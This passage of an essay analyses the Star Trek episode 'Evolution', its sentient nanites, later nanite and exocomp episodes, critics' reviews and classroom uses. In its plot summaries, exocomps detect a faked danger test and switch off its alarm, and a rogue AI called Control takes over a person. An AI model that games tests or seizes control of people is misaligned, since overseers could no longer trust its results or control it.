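So the nanites get a planet and the crew gets a working ship. Stubbs does best of all, since he gets his data and keeps his reputation. DeCandido complains in Reactor that a whole new species gets "fobbed off in a log entry," and that Wesley faces no consequences for making it, even though it nearly destroyed the ship. Quite a few other things are missing as well:

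- Nobody states that the nanites have a right to the planet, or to anything else. They get it as a favor, through the connections of the man who killed many of them.
- Stubbs faces no charge for the killings. Picard did threaten to have his head if the experiment harmed "any man, woman or child on my ship," but that leaves out nanites.
- Wesley gets no punishment. Doux Reviews points out that nobody lightens his schedule either, although overwork is why he fell asleep.
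- Nobody discusses what machines that eat computer parts and copy themselves will do to a planet, or whether anyone should keep an eye on them.
- Kavis Alpha IV may be a terrible place to live. If its name follows the usual *Star Trek* pattern, it is the fourth planet of the system that Stubbs came to watch, where a star is about to explode, and not for the last time.

The lack of a hearing stands out because Data had received one seven months earlier. In "The Measure of a Man" (February 1989), a Starfleet scientist wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more androids, and claims that Data is Starfleet's property. Picard defends Data, arguing that thousands of androids like him would be a race, and that the Federation, the union of planets that Starfleet serves, will be judged by how it treats them. The judge can't tell whether Data has a soul, but she rules that he is not property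 and may choose for himself.

The ruling gave Data a legal right that didn't depend on his captain liking him, though it left open whether he is conscious. The nanites get no such right. Ex Astris Scientia suggests that Data's case may have made it easier to recognize them, but notes no known legal proceedings about them. The difference in treatment is partly reasonable, because nobody was going to die while the court considered Data, whereas Picard had only a few hours to save a failing ship. The emergency explains why there was no hearing before the peace, but not why nobody proposes one afterward.

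The ending still has some merit. Doux Reviews liked how quickly the crew recognized the nanites as a race. Unlike Data, the nanites don't have to prove that they are conscious before they are given the new home they ask for. They also accept an apology from Stubbs, who wronged them. A trial they never asked for might have benefited the crew more than them. But their forgiveness did not, and could not, settle what should happen the next time someone makes a mind by accident.

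The thin ending may also have a simpler explanation. In remarks that Memory Alpha reprints, Piller said that neither he nor Wagner had an ending for the story, and that the episode "didn't quite come off." Kolbe, the director, thought the episode hadn't dealt properly with the loss of control over the nanites, which he considered a very serious issue. He suspected this was because Wesley's presence made everyone, including the writers, think of it as a children's show.

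## What later Star Trek, critics and teachers made of the episode

*Star Trek* largely drops the nanites after they get their own planet, Kavis Alpha IV, which no later episode visits. Other nanites appear fairly often, though, and how later crews treat them is the best evidence of whether recognizing the first ones as a people changed anything.

### Later nanites, and the exocomps

The series first returned to nanites a year later, in "The Best of Both Worlds, Part II" (September 1990), in which the Borg have captured Picard and are heading for Earth. According to Star Trek: Freedom's Wiki, Beverly Crusher suggests using nanites as a weapon against the Borg, but the crew drops the idea because preparing them would take several weeks and the Federation might not survive that long.

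This suggestion is strange coming from Beverly, who had been the nanites' main defender. She could reply that the nanites in her supply cupboard, unlike Wesley's, had not become a people. But she knows how easily that could change. Nanites that could cripple a Borg ship would probably have to multiply and cooperate too, so the plan risks creating another new people only to sacrifice them in a war. It might still have been right, since Worf's argument from self-defense is much stronger against the Borg than against the nanites. But the characters drop the plan because it would take too long. Nobody suggests asking the nanites of Kavis Alpha IV for help either, although they had already taken over one starship's computer and seem capable of helping.

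"The Quality of Life" (November 1992) returns to the question with exocomps, small flying repair robots that make their own tools and learn from each job. One of them refuses to enter a tunnel, which explodes shortly afterward, and Data suspects that it was protecting itself. To find out, the crew sends an exocomp to make a repair and fakes a dangerous overload while it works. An exocomp trying to survive should leave early, but this one stays. Data repeats the test many times before he notices that the exocomp has come back with a different tool from the one it took. It had worked out that the danger was false, finished the repair and switched off the alarm, which the test's designers had not allowed for.

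Picard and La Forge are then trapped on a station filling with radiation. Riker agrees to use the exocomps as bombs, with their controls altered so that they cannot refuse. Data locks the transporter to stop him. Riker gives way and lets the exocomps choose. They come up with their own plan, which saves both men, but one exocomp stays behind and does not survive.

"The Quality of Life" (1992) is a clearer example of protecting machine life on principle than "Evolution," where fear of the nanites gave the crew a selfish reason to make peace. The exocomps threaten nobody and have nothing to bargain with, but Data protects them at the risk of his captain's life. Picard approves afterward. Riker had been ready to use them, however, so the principle still depended on one officer's concern for it.

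The nanites could have helped Data's case. When he asks Beverly what counts as life, he points out that he neither grows nor reproduces, and she answers that he is unique. Neither mentions the nanites, although Beverly had told the ship's officers three years earlier that a new collective intelligence was living in their computer. The omission suggests that recognizing the nanites had not set a precedent.

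After that, *Star Trek* mostly treats nanites as equipment again. Richard Edwards (2024) writes in *Why are nanites causing havoc in a luxury space hotel?*, a short history for Space.com, that the doctors of both *Deep Space Nine* and *Voyager* use them for medicine. But in Freedom's Wiki's entry for the *Deep Space Nine* episode "Battle Lines" (1993), the station's doctor, Julian Bashir, only notices that some artificial microbes resemble nanites. In *Voyager*'s "Meld" (1996), the ship's doctor designs nanites that recognize unusual DNA and uses them to identify a murderer. That doctor is a hologram, and *Voyager* spends a good deal of time on whether he is a person, but it treats his nanites as forensic tools.

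Later *Star Trek* treated nanotechnology with suspicion, much as it treats genetic enhancement, and tied it to the Borg, as the m0vie blog points out. In the film *First Contact* (1996), the Borg inject their victims with what *Voyager* later explained as nanoprobes, microscopic machines that take over the body's cells and build implants. In the second season of *Discovery* (2019), a power-hungry AI called Control uses nanites to take over an intelligence agent named Leland. Worf had worried about something like this in "Evolution" when Data offered the nanites his body. But those nanites entered Data only with his permission and left him unharmed, while Control's are tools with no aims of their own, so there is no question of recognizing them as living beings. A post on startrek.website notes that *Discovery* takes place about a century before Picard's time, which means that Starfleet had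 good reason to be careful with nanites long before the events of "Evolution".

The animated comedy *Lower Decks* has used both exocomps and nanites, and the exocomps fared better. An exocomp named Peanut Hamper appeared in 2020 as a Starfleet ensign. When her shipmates asked her to go on a dangerous mission, she refused and beamed herself away. Data had risked his career to give exocomps roughly that choice. Nanites appeared the next year in "The Spy Humongous," where an officer knocks over a jar of them and they escape because the chief engineer had not screwed the lid on properly. The nanites in "Evolution" had also escaped from a container, which Wesley had left open.

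"The Best Exotic Nanite Hotel" (2024) is the closest to a sequel. A swarm of nanites has infested an enormous cruise ship and is eating its metal to make more nanites. One of the crew jokes about "pest control," but Starfleet's orders are to "humanely capture and study" the machines. This is gentler than the gamma radiation used on the nanites in "Evolution," but the word "humanely" and the use of traps are still more suited to animals than to a people. In Edwards's account, the traps only make the swarm grow, until it is a giant rolling ball that swallows several people.

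Edwards calls the swarm sentient, but the ending makes this doubtful, because the swarm collapses when the crew disrupts a signal that has been controlling it. The signal comes from a microscopic Starfleet ship from a parallel universe where everything is much smaller. The ship's officers have been using the nanites to gather power and materials for a way home. Gamma radiation might have killed these officers, which is a decent argument for using gentle methods even on something that is itself mindless.

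Ryan Britt's Inverse article *One Wild Star Trek AI Just Made a Surprising Comeback* connects this swarm to Wesley's nanites, which would have had sixteen years to spread from Kavis Alpha IV. Britt writes only that the episode "seems to suggest" this connection, and nothing in Edwards's account of the plot supports it. Nanites were standard medical supplies, so a swarm could have started almost anywhere. If Britt is right, Starfleet would be trapping members of a civilization to which it had given a home, which makes the settlement look worse. No story revokes the nanites' recognition, but it seems to have covered only one colony, and later crews who meet nanites start over.

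### What its makers and the critics thought

Piller called "Evolution" a "B-episode" in an interview that Memory Alpha quotes. He regretted the missing ending, but he was proud of some of the character scenes and did not dislike the episode as a whole. Kolbe liked having a scientist who pushes ahead and then faces a consequence he had not considered, that nobody controls the nanites. He wanted that issue taken more seriously, but in another interview he asked for "less tech and more character" and felt that the technology had overshadowed the return of Wesley's mother.

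Kolbe's two complaints are hard to satisfy together. With less technology, the episode would have had even less time for the loss of control, unless Piller had made the characters quarrel about it. They could have quarreled over Wesley's silence while La Forge searches for the fault, but nobody confronts him.

Mark Jones and Lance Parkin are harsher in their guide *Beyond the Final Frontier*. They think the story never settles on whether it is about scientific responsibility or mothers and sons, and so "ends up being about nothing very much." That seems too harsh, since Stubbs ties the two halves together. But the episode lacks a scene that connects Beverly's worry about her son with her defense of the nanites.

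DeCandido, in Reactor, gave the episode 5 out of 10. He enjoyed seeing Wesley endanger the ship for once instead of saving it, and thought Kolbe made the malfunctions very atmospheric, but found little that stood out. Zack Handlen (2010), in The A.V. Club, gave it a B but admitted he might be overrating it because the previous season's opener was so bad. He objected mainly that the ending solves everybody's problems without anyone having to sacrifice anything. He also found the nanites dull and the danger from them generic.

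Handlen does credit the series with sticking to its principles. He writes that once Beverly suggests the trouble might be more than a glitch, the discussion changes "without hesitation." James Hunt disliked how quickly this happens. In Den of Geek's *Revisiting Star Trek TNG* (2014), he complains that the crew is "terrifyingly blasé" about Wesley having created intelligent life, given the fuss everyone makes over Data. He wanted more of the characters and philosophy and less of the technology.

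A crew that quickly accepts a new people may have already thought hard about such questions, or may not be thinking about them at all. Hunt's view is more convincing, because the crew never manages to explain to Stubbs why the nanites should be spared. Handlen is right that the crew starts from a generous assumption, and that has some value, but they don't hold to it under pressure.

The most favorable reviews are mostly about Piller, and hardly anyone recommends the episode for its nanites. The m0vie blog finds a stronger sense of purpose in "Evolution" than in almost anything the series had done before, though it concedes that the script is not "bold or ground-breaking." It praises the episode for treating Wesley as a lonely teenager with a problem, after earlier scripts had made him a prodigy who solved everyone else's problems. Eruditorum Press gives the episode "almost-classic status"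 and says Wesley keeps it from being a classic, because even a sensible story about him makes everything else revolve around him.

### In classrooms, and in writing about AI

Teachers and popular science writers had more use for the nanites. In November 2010, Ruth Suehle suggested the episode in Wired as a way to teach nanotechnology, in a list of five ways to teach science with *Star Trek*. It would work well for parts of the subject, since students can easily picture a machine that fits inside a cell, and the nanites' spread through the computer core could introduce a lesson on doubling. But students would also learn the 1986 view of nanotechnology, in which useful machines copy themselves, an idea Drexler had given up by 2004. Teachers would need to warn them that nothing in real nanotechnology corresponds to the nanites' jump from copying themselves to thinking.

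Freedom's Wiki has a list of a nanite's parts that could be used in the same lesson. One part is a gyro block named after the Japanese comic *Ranma ½*, presumably as a joke by someone in the art department. Another is an "emergency dissolve system," which would have prevented much of the trouble in the episode if anyone had used it. A class could discuss why such a safeguard might fail, or who would have to be awake to trigger it.

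The episode took its premise from the popular version of nanotechnology, and in the book *Star Trek Science Logs* (1998) André Bormanis, a science adviser to the series, used its nanites to introduce Drexler's ideas. According to Memory Alpha, the book's pages on them include Drexler's prediction that tiny machines would make space colonies affordable by building the habitats before the colonists arrived. The visual effects artist Doug Drexler, who shares the engineer's surname, made the book's diagram of a nanite.

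*Send in the Nanites*, Jon Sung's StarTrek.com article on medical nanites, treats the episode more lightly. It opens with Wesley's accident, then turns to what the machines were for, and it mentions their emergent intelligence to make a joke about Wesley's grade. Sung's case for medical nanites is much like Drexler's for cell repair, but he adds that present-day medicine has to bathe whole tissues in drugs because its tools are too clumsy for single cells. Sung was writing for XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions, and the article also promotes a $10 million contest to build a portable medical scanner like the ones in the series.

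In April 2011, Alex Knapp put "Evolution" on a Forbes list of the ten best *Star Trek* episodes about the singularity, the idea that machines will one day improve themselves beyond human control or understanding. He also compared the episode with "The Quality of Life." The choice makes sense because the nanites improve themselves without anyone having planned it, although in the end they only want somewhere else to live.

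Theme Ontology's *Evolution story*, an entry in a database that tags fiction by theme, lists "AI rights" among the episode's major themes. According to its note, Stubbs denies the nanites have rights and others disagree. The label fits what is at stake but slightly overstates how much the dialogue is about rights, since the crew mostly argues about whether the nanites are intelligent. The entry ranks four themes above it, including Stubbs's obsession and his life's work. The tag helps people find the episode, but it isn't evidence that anyone working on AI rights has drawn on the episode.

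No substantial discussion of the episode is well known in AI safety or AI ethics, though it is hard to say how many passing mentions it has had. Scholarship on artificial life in *Star Trek* concentrates on androids, holograms and supercomputers. This isn't very surprising, since Data appears throughout seven seasons and has a court hearing about his status, while the nanites have a few minutes of dialogue, all in Data's voice. A writer who wants an example of machines copying themselves out of control can also cite Drexler, who did the calculations.
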